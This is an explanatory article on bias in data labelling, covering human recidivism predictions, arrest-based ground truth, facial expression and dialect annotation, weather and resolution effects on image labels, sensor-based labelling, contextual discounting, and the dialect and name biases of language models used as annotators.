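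Individual participants in the repeat predicted reoffending for about 58% of Black defendants and 44% of white ones, as implied by their error rates and the base rates of 57% and 37%. They were almost right about how many Black defendants would reoffend, though often wrong about which, and they overestimated the number of white reoffenders. The demographic parity gap was about 14 points, while perfect predictions would have produced a gap of 20. These answers don't support the claim in Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* that the crowd predicted reoffending too often for Black defendants and too rarely for white ones.

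People often overestimate the risk of an uncommon outcome, which may be why the excess was larger for white defendants. In one experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again for a violent crime, and only 11% were. Participants knew this rate, but without feedback they were right only 60% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 89% of the time. With feedback they reached 83%. Most annotators get no feedback of this kind, so they may give many false positives in any item group with a low base rate.

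### Why hiding race did not remove the difference

Dressel and Farid also ran a version that stated each defendant's race. The racial difference in error rates and the overall results for the combined votes were nearly the same. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2019) reports 67.0% accuracy without race and 66.5% with it. The overall false positive rate was 32.3% without race and 32.4% with it.

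Hiding race from participants does not hide the features correlated with it. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that age and the number of prior convictions are enough to match the accuracy of COMPAS, and participants saw both. If either feature is distributed differently across groups, it can produce a gap in error rates, as insults did in the online comments example. *Predictably unequal* points out that COMPAS's error rates also differed by race, even though race was not an input.

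An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that in every group, 60% of people with a long criminal record reoffend, and 30% of people with a short record do. A participant who cannot see which group each person belongs to predicts that everyone with a long record will reoffend.

| Per 100 defendants | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Long records | 70 | 40 |
| Short records | 30 | 60 |
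| Actually reoffend | 51 | 42 |
| False positive rate | 28 of 49 (57%) | 16 of 58 (28%) |
| False negative rate | 9 of 51 (18%) | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| Accuracy | 63% | 66% |

The participant treats identical files identically, and a prediction of reoffending is right 60% of the time in both groups. Yet among people who do not reoffend, those in group 1 are twice as likely as those in the other group to be predicted to reoffend.

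Many statisticians object to treating a gap in error rates as proof of bias. Bansak summarises their argument that a common cut-off normally produces different error rates when groups differ in underlying risk, and that equalising the rates requires a separate cut-off for each group, which may be unethical or illegal. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) shows that COMPAS passes another test of fairness, because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffend at about the same rate.

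The objection is right that unequal error rates alone do not show that participants were prejudiced. But a method for combining labels has to deal with the errors whatever their cause. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If the difference comes from the files, more informative files might remove it, but hiding race or recruiting less prejudiced annotators will not.

Mallari and colleagues tested whether participants would react to race if it were harder to overlook. They recruited 1,600 people, gave no feedback, and showed the defendant's race as a word, a photograph of a matching person, both or neither. Neither the word nor the photograph alone had a significant effect. Together, they lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants from 48.6% to 44.7% and raised their false negative rate from 28.3% to 30.0%. The rates for white defendants did not change significantly. Showing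 both therefore narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants from about 11 percentage points to 6.5.

A second experiment, with another 1,600 people, separated race from the rest of the file. Each participant saw the same 20 files three times, mixed together, once with a Black person's photograph and label, once with a white person's, and once with neither. Participants predicted reoffending for 54.0% of the files when the defendant appeared to be Black and 55.0% when the defendant appeared to be white. Only female participants' answers changed significantly. The direct effect of race was about one percentage point, in the opposite direction to the gap in false positives, which supports the view that the gap comes from the files.

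This result may not carry over to courtrooms. Crowd workers who notice that a study is about race may try not to seem prejudiced, and judges meet the defendant in person. Mallari and colleagues also cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants who used a risk assessment tool were more likely to predict a higher risk for Black defendants.

### When the record of the truth is biased

Participants answered a question about committing a crime, but the data record arrests. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes the outcome in the same data as rearrest. Someone who reoffends and is never caught is therefore labelled as not having reoffended. If police watch one group more closely, the "true" labels miss a smaller share of that group's reoffenders.

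Such a record can understate the bias against Black defendants. Suppose that two groups each contain 100 people, and 50 people in each group really reoffend. Police catch 45 of the 50 in the closely watched group and 30 of the 50 in the other. In both groups, a participant predicts reoffending for 70% of those who really reoffend and 40% of those who don't.

| Per 100 people | Closely watched group | Other group |
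|---|---|---|
| Really reoffend | 50 | 50 |
| Reoffend and are caught | 45 | 30 |
| No new arrest on record | 55 | 70 |
| Of these, participant predicted reoffending | 23.5 | 34 |
| False positive rate according to the record | 43% | 49% |

When predictions are scored against the record, the participant appears harsher on the group that the police watch less, because many of the apparent false positives in that group are correct predictions about people who were never caught. If Broward County's police watched Black residents more closely, this effect would have reduced the measured gap in false positives, not created it. The example assumes that the chance of being caught does not depend on what is in the file, so the result could be different if police pay special attention to people with long records.

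People whom police watch closely also collect more convictions for the same behaviour, so a participant who relies on the past convictions in the files will overestimate these people's risk. The objection from base rates has the same weakness, because it treats the recorded rates of 57% and 37% as the real ones. In the invented example, the recorded base rates are 45% and 30% although the real ones are equal. Dressel and Farid's data therefore show that predictions err differently for Black and white defendants when arrests count as the truth, but not how large the difference would be if every crime were on record.

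### The same smile on a man and a woman

With photographs of faces, researchers can try to hold the relevant features constant and test whether the person's group still affects the label. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (Chen and Joo, 2021) uses a coding system that defines happiness as two muscle movements, one that raises the cheeks and one that pulls up the corners of the lips. Chen and Joo used a program to detect these movements in several collections of labelled photographs, then compared how often annotators had labelled men and women "happy" when the program found the same movements. The table shows the results for three collections of web photographs with human labels.

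| Collection | Both movements: men / women labelled happy | Neither movement: men / women labelled happy |
|---|---|---|
| ExpW | 80.1% / 87.0% | 17.6% / 21.5% |
| RAF-DB | 80.8% / 90.5% | 19.7% / 19.2% |
| AffectNet | 77.8% / 86.0% | 8.6% / 12.5% |

If the muscle movements are taken as the truth, the ExpW and AffectNet labels show directional bias, since women get more correct "happy" labels than men and also more false ones. In RAF-DB, women get more correct "happy" labels but not more false ones, so annotators were more accurate on women's faces. This difference remained even though about 40 people labelled each RAF-DB image. Men, by contrast, were more likely to be labelled "angry". Chen and Joo attribute both results to stereotypes, and cite psychological research in which observers judged women's faces to be happier than men's when the smiles were equally intense.

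The program's mistakes weaken this evidence. Chen and Joo checked it against 24,600 images coded by experts and found it about equally accurate for men and women, at 86% for the cheeks and nearly 89% for the lips. They conclude that any remaining difference must come from the annotators, but this does not follow if women smile more often than men in the photographs. Suppose that 60% of the women and 40% of the men are smiling, and that the program is right 88% of the time for both. Among the faces where the program detects a smile, 92% of the women and 83% of the men are really smiling. Even annotators who never made a mistake would then produce a gap of 9 points, about as large as the ones in the table.

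Chen and Joo also found no significant difference between men and women in photographs taken in laboratories. They suggest this is because experts vet such collections more carefully. But people in laboratory photographs pose on instruction, so men and women display each expression about equally often, and the program's mistakes would not create a gap there anyway. The laboratory collections are also small, with 980 and 1,207 images. In one of them, women with only the lip movement got the "happy" label 10 percentage points more often than men, but the difference was not statistically significant.

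Chen and Joo also trained a model on the ExpW labels and tested it on posed photographs in which equal shares of men and women were happy. The model labelled 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men happy, when the correct figure was 36.3% for both. The difference almost disappeared after they changed some labels so that men and women with the same detected movements were equally often labelled "happy". However, they also balanced the numbers of men and women with each combination of movements, which may explain part of the reduction. Stereotyping is still a plausible cause of at least part of the original gap, but the study does not establish how much.

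### Dialect and offensiveness without an agreed truth

Whether a tweet is offensive depends on who wrote it and who reads it. Some words are insults from outsiders but friendly among members of the group they once targeted. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two large collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers. They used a program to estimate, from each tweet's words, how likely it was to be in African American English. Tweets with a higher estimated probability were more often labelled "offensive" in one collection (correlation 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35).

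These correlations do not measure errors. Collection of the first dataset began with a list of terms from a hate speech database, which may have brought in different kinds of tweets from different dialects. Sap and colleagues state that they assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

Their experiment is stronger evidence because it varies what annotators know while keeping the tweets the same. Separate groups of crowd workers labelled a sample of 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each condition. One group saw only the text. Another also saw the estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a sign of the author's race. A third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

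| What workers saw | "Offensive to you" | "Could be offensive to anyone" |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Text and dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Text and likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the reductions are statistically significant except the effect of dialect on "offensive to you". The reductions suggest that part of the lean towards "offensive" comes from annotators who don't recognise the dialect or don't take it into account. Annotators need to know the group here because it affects what the words mean. Hiding sensitive attributes would leave them with the text alone, and they gave the most "offensive" labels in that condition.

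Sap and colleagues acknowledge that a wish not to seem prejudiced could also have influenced the workers, three quarters of whom were white. The instructions supplied information but also drew attention to race, so workers might have become more lenient without understanding the tweets any better.

The experiment also cannot show that the new labels are more accurate. Among workers who saw only the text, changing the question from "offensive to you" to "offensive to anyone" raised the share of "yes" answers by 16 points, a larger shift than either kind of extra information produced. The more lenient workers may have become less accurate if the true label is whether anybody could take offence, but they probably became more accurate if it is how speakers of the dialect would understand the tweet. To measure accuracy on such a task, an organisation must first decide whose judgement counts, then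 collect labels from those people to serve as the truth.

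## Weather, resolution and sensors as context

Many of the errors people make on particular groups of items come from lack of exposure and misleading case files. Rain, fog, darkness and coarse resolution instead remove information from a recording before anyone labels it. A raindrop on a lens can hide a vehicle completely, and training will not help an annotator find it in that image.

### Information that no annotator can recover

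Suppose raindrops hide the vehicle in 30% of the rainy images that contain one. Each annotator finds 90% of the visible vehicles and reports a vehicle in 10% of the images where none is visible, and so labels 66% of the images with vehicles correctly. If five annotators erred independently, a majority vote would be correct for 78% of these images. But the same vehicles are hidden from all five, so the vote is correct for only about 70%, and adding more annotators would not raise that figure. Recording that it rained does not solve this, because it does not identify the images in which a drop hides the vehicle. Finding the hidden vehicles requires a different view of the scene, such as a later video frame or a radar reading.

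Singer and colleagues, one of whom works at the railway company SNCF, do not describe the industrial problems behind their rain example, and they use no weather data in their experiments. In one simulation, annotators' accuracy ranges from 50% to 100% in one item group and from 60% to 100% in the other. These ranges could represent rainy and dry weather, but they were assumed rather than measured. It is also unclear whether equal shares of positive labels in rain and in dry weather would be desirable.

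### How people label cloudy images

Research on low-visibility images pays little or no attention to how visibility affects labelling, according to Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen (2026), in *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images*. They measured the effect under water, where suspended particles scatter light and blur the view. Each of the 104 volunteers outlined the objects, such as rocks and mugs, in three photographs from a set showing five scenes at low, medium and high turbidity (cloudiness). Because the scenes did not move, the correct outlines could come from clear images of the same objects rather than from the turbid ones.

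Volunteers missed more objects as the water became cloudier, and were more likely to find objects that were bright or close to the camera. At medium turbidity they sometimes reported too many objects, for example by outlining several bright patches on one rock as separate objects. At high turbidity they tended to miss the rock, outline it roughly or mark only its bright spots. The direction of the errors can therefore change as a single condition becomes more severe. A feature that records only "clear" or "cloudy" would average the two patterns, just as one that records only "rain" would average drizzle and downpour.

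The loss was also uneven within each image. Even at high turbidity, the best outline in each scene overlapped the true one by 89% to 97% (the area the two outlines share, divided by the area that either covers). Humblot-Renaux and colleagues conclude that turbidity limits what people can identify, but that some objects stay recognisable at much higher turbidity than others.

Annotators also disagreed when the water was clear. Of the 79 people who labelled clear images, 12 outlined the LEGO board at the bottom of the tub as an object, and two outlined only the plastic sea creatures. Much of the variation between annotators was unrelated to visibility. Researchers using only cloudy images would have mistaken disagreements about what counts as an object for an effect of the water.

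### Returning in clear weather

Researchers can get a better view of an outdoor scene by returning to it on a clear day. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected 4,006 driving images in Switzerland, divided almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. They drove each route again in clear daytime weather and used GPS readings to match each image with a clear one from nearly the same viewpoint.

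Professional annotators then gave every pixel a class, such as "road" or "person", in two stages. First they drafted the labels from the bad-weather image alone and left a pixel blank unless its class was beyond doubt. Then they looked at the clear image and the bad-weather video, filled in blanks and corrected mistakes. A mask records every pixel whose label changed between the stages. The process took an average of 3.3 hours per image.

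About 85% of pixels had the same label in both stages, 7.5% changed, and 7.5% stayed blank because the extra material did not settle them. Sakaridis and colleagues describe the changed pixels as too ambiguous to label in the draft. The mask therefore mostly shows where information was missing, and is little help in estimating how often annotators would have been wrong if forced to answer. It probably also misses some lost information about traffic, since the cars and pedestrians in the bad-weather image were gone on the clear day and annotators had only the neighbouring video frames for them.

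These shares cover all four conditions together, but tests on computer models allow an indirect comparison between them. The scores below measure the overlap between the regions marked by one model, DeepLabv3+, and the true ones, averaged over 19 classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the last row, the model receives the mask and can withdraw its answer on exactly the doubtful pixels, and the scoring counts each withdrawal as correct.

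| DeepLabv3+ | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear daytime images | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| Trained on the same condition | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| Gain from knowing the doubtful pixels | 4.4 | 7.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Training on the right condition raised the score by 23 to 34 points, so much of the initial weakness came from unfamiliarity. Unfamiliarity may also explain some of doctors' errors on dark skin. Knowing which pixels were doubtful helped most at night and second most in fog. Two other models showed almost the same pattern, with gains of about 9 points at night and 1.5 in rain. This suggests that darkness and fog hid more than rain or snow did. However, the gain also depends on how often the model was wrong on the doubtful pixels, and the four sets show different scenes.

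Rain had a small effect even though Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the parts of each recording where the rain was intense. But in rain the camera sat behind the windscreen, which wipers can clear. Rain might have a much larger effect on images from a roadside or trackside camera without wipers.

The effect of a condition also depends on the true label. Night was the hardest condition overall, but the model trained on each condition scored lowest on people in fog, at 53.5 compared with 67.4 at night. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest this is because fog lowers contrast and distant people cover few pixels. Roads and pavements were hardest to separate in snow, which makes them look alike. A single accuracy figure for each condition would hide these differences, so a model of the errors needs a confusion matrix for each one.

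Labelling projects that ignore weather can produce unreliable test data. Sakaridis and colleagues criticise BDD100K, a large earlier collection, for labelling bad-weather images in the same way as clear ones, which led to errors in the ground truth. But their own method excludes unlabelled pixels from training and testing, so the scores do not cover the places where visibility was worst.

*MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024) reduces this gap with additional sensors. Its 2,500 driving images come with readings from a lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), a radar and an event camera (which records changes in brightness). In the second stage, annotators saw the lidar and event data, along with neighbouring frames and a clear-weather recording. This let them label regions that were unreadable in the camera image but recognisable in the other material, so the labels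 covered more of each image. Annotators could leave a pixel blank, or mark that they recognised its class but not which object it belonged to, as with the blurred boundary between two parked cars. Most methods for combining votes expect labels of 0 or 1, which leave no way to record either kind of doubt.

### Damaged buildings from three heights

Low resolution removes information in a similar way. After a hurricane, responders need to know which buildings are damaged, and the available images may come from drones, crewed aircraft or satellites. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Can be Deceiving*, analysed 74,128 building labels from such images. Of the 187 annotators, 179 were school students, most of them in high school. They watched a seven-minute lesson on the damage scale, worked for about 45 minutes with live feedback and then continued alone.

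One annotator labelled each image tile, and one reviewer then approved, edited or rejected the labels. Finally, a committee inspected every building and settled its label. The table shows how often the committee changed the annotators' initial labels and how often it changed the labels that had passed review.

| Source | Width of one pixel | Buildings | Initial labels revised | Reviewed labels revised |
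|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | about 3 cm | 20,041 | unknown | 6.85% |
| Crewed aircraft | about 15 cm | 20,695 | 25.27% | 14.05% |
| Satellite | about 30 cm | 33,392 | 36.95% | 20.86% |

The initial drone figure is missing because the labelling software did not keep those labels, which the team noticed only after the reviews. For the other two sources, review cut the committee's revisions by about 44%. If it had done the same for drone images, the initial rate would have been about 12%, but no data support that guess.

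Annotators did not slow down for the coarser images. The median time per building outline was 2.0 seconds for drone images, 1.3 for crewed aircraft and 1.7 for satellites. They may not have noticed when an image had too little detail to label reliably.

The direction of the revisions also differed. Among the committee's changes that raised or lowered the initial damage grade, 62% raised it for crewed aircraft, while 56% lowered it for satellites. By the committee's standard, annotators therefore tended to report too little damage in crewed-aircraft images and too much in satellite images. Many buildings straddled two or more tiles, and when their pieces had different labels, the software kept the highest damage grade, which may explain part of the satellite result. This rule can't explain the underreporting in crewed-aircraft images.

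Most disagreements between reviewers and the committee involved labels that reviewers had left unchanged. The committee accepted 77% of the reviewers' changes to satellite labels, but revised 20% of the satellite labels that reviewers had not changed. People who check existing labels may trust them too readily, and *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) lists overtrust in automatic labels among the causes of biased annotation. Manzini and colleagues recommend concentrating review on the coarser sources.

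Some of the committee's revisions may have replaced one uncertain judgement with another rather than corrected an error. Nobody inspected the buildings on the ground for this comparison, and the committee worked from satellite images, so it lacked the same details as the annotators. If damage to a roof is invisible from orbit, the annotator, the reviewer and the committee may all call the roof intact, and the revision rate will not reflect the error.

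The study also can't show that resolution alone caused the differences. The drone images covered eight disasters, the crewed-aircraft images six and the satellite images three. The sources also had mostly different annotators, since only 22 of the 187 labelled more than one. Satellite images differ from drone images in viewing angle and atmospheric interference as well as in pixel size. The consistent ordering at every stage is good evidence that labels from the coarser sources were less settled, but it does not show how accurate the labels were or how much finer images would have improved them.

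### When the annotator is a sensor

Sensors can supply labels without any human judgement. *FogDrive* (2026), a collection of simulated driving scenes with several densities of fog, takes its vehicle labels from lidar. It keeps an object only if at least five lidar points fall on it. The simulator tracks the position of every vehicle, so the project could check the labels in 8,096 images against a complete record.

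A detection model trained on the foggy images found 64% of the vehicles in light fog, 67% in moderate fog and 59% in dense fog. Of its detections, 83%, 77% and 85% respectively were correct. In dense fog the model therefore missed the largest share of vehicles, but its detections were the most reliable, so comparing only one of these measures would give a misleading picture of fog's effect.

Real roads have no complete record of this kind, and objects missed by a lidar-based labelling rule can go unnoticed there. Brödermann and colleagues show a bad-weather scene in which the lidar data are too poor for labelling objects in three dimensions, although annotators could still outline the distant cars in the camera image. A five-point rule would leave any of these cars unlabelled if fewer than five lidar points fell on it. Testing would then not penalise a model for missing that car, and might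 penalise it for detecting it.

Sensor errors can vary with race as well as weather. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining red and infrared light through a finger and measuring how much passes. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and many devices read too high on darker skin. In a 2020 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Sjoding and colleagues examined hospital patients whose oximeters showed a reassuring oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%. Blood tests taken at about the same time showed a saturation below 88% in 11.7% of measurements for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients.

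If "low oxygen" is the positive label, readings that are too high produce more false negatives, which is a directional bias. The two percentages give the share of reassuring readings that were wrong. Unlike false negative rates, they also depend on how common low oxygen was in each group.

The tests that regulators required were too small to measure the difference well. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2013 guidance recommended that at least two participants or 15% of the total, whichever was larger, have dark skin. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance calling for larger studies with a wider range of skin tones. Gold tasks have the same sample-size problem when they contain too few items from one group.

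### Contextual discounting

Engineers who combine sensors often know that one of them is unreliable for certain objects. Mercier, Quost and Denœux (2006), in *Refined modeling of sensor reliability in the belief function framework*, propose contextual discounting as a way to use that knowledge. Their "context" is the true class of the object, such as airplane or rocket, rather than weather, which they mention only in the introduction as another influence on sensors.

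The method uses belief functions, which can assign weight to a set of classes as well as to a single class. Weight on "airplane or rocket" means the evidence points to one of the two without favouring either. Belief functions suit fog and darkness because they distinguish a lack of information from evidence that two answers are equally likely.

In their example, an aerial target is an airplane, a helicopter or a rocket, and a sensor divides its weight equally between airplane and rocket. Ordinary discounting at a rate of 0.4 treats the sensor as equally unreliable for every type of target, and moves 40% of all weight to "any of the three". Contextual discounting at the same rate can instead treat the sensor as unreliable only when the target is an airplane.

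| Weight on | Airplane | Rocket | Airplane or rocket | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor's report | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After ordinary discounting | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| After contextual discounting | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The weight on "airplane" stays the same in the last row because the sensor never misclassifies a helicopter or a rocket as an airplane. It may misclassify an airplane as a rocket, so 40% of the weight on "rocket" moves to "airplane or rocket". In general, a fraction α_k of the weight on every set without class k moves to the same set with k added, where α_k is the discount rate for k.

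The effect is easiest to see in the plausibility of a class, which is the total weight on all sets that contain it:

new plausibility of k = 1 − (1 − α_k)(1 − old plausibility of k)

The plausibility of an airplane rises from 0.5 to 0.7, while a rocket stays at 0.5 and a helicopter at 0. Ordinary discounting would raise all three, to 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, making a helicopter a serious possibility although there is no evidence for one.

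Engineers can set the rates from expert knowledge or learn them from objects whose class they know. To learn them, they choose the rates that bring the plausibilities as close as possible to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Mercier and colleagues illustrate this with two sensors and four objects. When they tuned each sensor separately, the rates for airplanes were 0.24 and 0.26, and all others were 0. When they tuned the sensors together, the airplane rates rose to 0.45 and 0.39, and the second sensor's rate for helicopters became 1. As they acknowledge, four objects are far too few to trust these numbers, but the change shows that the best rate for a sensor can depend on which other sensors it is used with.

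A discount rate resembles one row of a confusion matrix, since both depend on the true class. But the row also shows which wrong answers the sensor tends to give, while the rate gives only how far to distrust the sensor's report if the object belongs to that class. With three classes, discounting therefore needs three numbers per sensor, while a confusion matrix needs six.

Accounting for weather would require a separate set of rates for each condition, an extension that Mercier and colleagues do not test. Suppose the rate for airplanes were 0.1 in clear air and 0.4 in fog. If the sensor put all its weight on "rocket", the plausibility of an airplane would equal the rate for the current weather. To learn the fog rate, engineers would need recordings of known airplanes in fog, so they would have to identify the targets by some means that fog does not affect.

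## Language models as annotators

A language model can label text from an instruction, which makes it a cheap substitute for a crowd worker. Like a crowd worker, it may label some kinds of text less accurately than others. It can often infer from a name or a dialect who wrote a text or whom it describes, and its labels may change accordingly.

### From a prompt to a label

A language model calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text so far. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, compare this to logistic regression. The model turns its input into a long list of numbers, h, that represents patterns in the text, and it has learned a list of weights, w, for each token. If the prompt asks for 1 when a comment is toxic and 0 when it is not, then

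P(1) / P(0) = e^((w₁ − w₀) · h)

With randomness switched off, the model returns the more probable token. A model that reasons before answering does the same, but its input also includes its own reasoning.

Nothing restricts h to features relevant to toxicity. Names and dialect help to predict text, so h is likely to reflect them too. If a dialect often appeared near angry words in the training data, the dialect alone may push the answer towards 1. Grammar alone can be enough to affect how a model responds to a dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models and found that double negatives such as "ain't nobody" were among the strongest triggers of a preference for continuing in standard English.

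Developers train models further to avoid offensive output, but this may not remove the underlying associations. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, measured the probabilities ten models assigned to various adjectives after sentences with the same meaning in different varieties of English. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. A similar shift would change a label only if it were large enough to change which answer is more probable.

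### Changing only the name or the dialect

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, collected more than 4 million labels from 19 models made by nine organisations. The first experiment used 211 short self-introductions, which differed within each pair only in the first name. Each name was associated with Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or white people in the United States. Models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, such as whether they were aggressive or hireable. The introductions avoided vocabulary relevant to the questions, so the name was often the only clue.

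The second experiment used 35 pairs of texts, each with one version in standard American English and one in African American English. Both versions had the same content, but the African American English version had grammatical features such as "ain't" or a missing "is". Fifteen pairs were introductions and 20 were confrontational or frustrated messages. The models received no information about race or dialect beyond the text itself.

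The table shows differences in the share of "yes" answers, averaged over the 19 models.

| Question | Black names minus white names | African American English minus standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.009 | −0.774 |
| Educated speaker | −0.020 | −0.688 |
| Hireable | +0.031 | −0.305 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.060 | −0.148 |
| Aggressive | +0.012 | not given |
| Toxic | not asked | +0.091 |

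Dialect had a far larger effect than names. The gaps for professional tone and educated speaker were statistically significant in all 19 models, and 18 models rated the messages in African American English as more toxic. A Black name produced only 12 extra "aggressive" labels per 1,000 texts. This increase appeared in 18 models but was statistically significant in only one. Agreement among the 18 is weaker evidence than 18 separate studies would be, because the models labelled the same texts and may have similar training data. Some of the Black women's names, such as Bessie, Hattie and Mable, may also suggest an older person.

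All 19 models rated Black names as more hireable than white ones, and Arab names had an even larger advantage of 0.076. But all 19 rated writers of African American English as less hireable. An auditor who checked only names and hiring would wrongly conclude that these models never disadvantage Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected for discrimination by name, which is easy to test and attracts public attention, while neglecting dialect, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

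The dialect gaps may be smaller in ordinary use, because the models received texts in batches of ten that could mix the two dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found that models showed more dialect bias when they rated two versions of a tweet together than when they rated each alone. The experiment's judgements, about 144,000 in total, also cover only 35 pairs of texts. Törnberg's main test correctly treats each pair as one observation, but so few constructed texts cannot represent how people write.

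### What a gap reveals without a true label

Nobody knows the true answers to Törnberg's questions, but the gaps still reveal errors. If two versions of a text have the same content, they should have the same true label, whatever it is. When a model labels them differently, at least one label is wrong. It follows that

error rate in one dialect + error rate in the other ≥ size of the gap

A toxicity gap of 0.091 therefore means an average error rate of at least 4.6% across the two versions. Matching also gives both groups the same base rate, so a real difference between the groups cannot explain the gap. This removes one of the main weaknesses of the demographic parity gap.

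The model may label harmless messages as toxic in African American English or miss toxic ones in standard English, and the gap does not show which. As with any parity gap, the model may be equally accurate in both dialects despite the gap, and a gap of zero would not show that its labels are correct.

All of this assumes that dialect does not change the correct answer. That is a safe assumption for questions such as whether the person has been in prison, to which Llama 4 Maverick answered "yes" for 22% of the introductions in African American English and none of those in standard English. It is less safe for "professional tone", which some people use to mean standard grammar, although Törnberg argues that the penalty has no linguistic basis. Models may also have understood "educated speaker" as a question about style. That would explain why the gap for having attended university was only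 −0.061, though this gap might also be small because models rarely answered "yes" for either version.

### Newer models and known answers

Törnberg ran the tests between January and March 2026 on models including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers have since released stronger models. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four newer models from Chinese developers in September 2026, on hate speech with known labels. They filled each of 421 sentence templates with seven groups, such as women, Muslims or immigrants. The item group is the group that a sentence targets, so the study did not test the effect of the writer's dialect.

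All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95%. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Differences on harmless sentences were mostly small, so the models leaned towards "not hateful" for women without gaining much accuracy there. Hy4 often explained a missed sentence about women as personal dislike, but labelled the same words as hatred of a group when they were about, for example, trans people.

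Clearer instructions did not solve the problem. When Wang and Song added the test's own definition of hate speech to the instructions, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, Hy4's gap for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. Hy4's gap for immigrants, whom the definition does not list, rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. An instruction meant to make labels more consistent can therefore create a new difference between groups of items.

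### Whose labels the model predicts

Two other studies from 2026 appear to bear on the same question but vary the annotator instead of the item. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) told 17 older models to label Bangla comments as an annotator with a given identity, such as "female" or "journalist", or with its opposite. (In places, the paper instead describes the identities as those of people mentioned in the comments.) The share of labels that changed ranged from 0.86% to 31.45%, depending on the model and the identity. Some of the changes may be general instability, because several models also changed their labels when the instructions were reworded.

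The second study is *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* by Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026). It compares a model's labels with those of individual people and asks whether the model predicts some groups of people less accurately. In an additional analysis, Mehrotra and colleagues tested one model, gpt-oss-120b, on irony, sarcasm and hate speech. They report that none of 21 tests found a significant difference in error between annotator groups after correction for multiple testing. (Their table lists 24 tests, but none would be significant with that number either.)

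This result does not conflict with Törnberg's. Suppose that a model mislabels 40% of tweets in one dialect and 10% of other tweets, whichever annotator's answers serve as the truth. If every annotator group labels equal numbers of both kinds of tweet, the model's error rate is 25% for each group. Comparing annotator groups would then show no difference, although the model is four times as likely to mislabel a tweet in that dialect.

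The result is also limited evidence about annotator groups. On sarcasm, with one kind of prompt, the model disagreed with Black annotators 38% of the time and with other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time. Only 117 labels came from Black annotators, so the difference could be real or due to chance. The study's main experiments did find large differences between groups. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2's estimates of how offensive people find Reddit comments were off by 28 percentage points for people aged 50 and over, and by 14 for people aged 18 to 34.

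Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group does not reliably solve the problem. Mehrotra and colleagues found that it often made the estimates worse. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) reports that it often failed to help on sexist tweets. Annotators' demographics explained only about 8% of the variation in human labels for those tweets.

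### Errors that models share

Combining models helps when their errors differ, but Törnberg's models mostly erred in the same direction. Averaging the answers of all 19 would still leave a toxicity gap of 0.091 between the dialects, because the gap in the averaged answers equals the average of the models' gaps. Adding more models would make this figure more stable but would not bring it closer to zero.

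Models also tend to fail on the same individual items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two AI responses. They express the value of n models as an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. For GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, ρ was 0.56 on one set of questions, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The formula describes only how much random variation remains, so even a high n_eff does not rule out a bias that all the models share.

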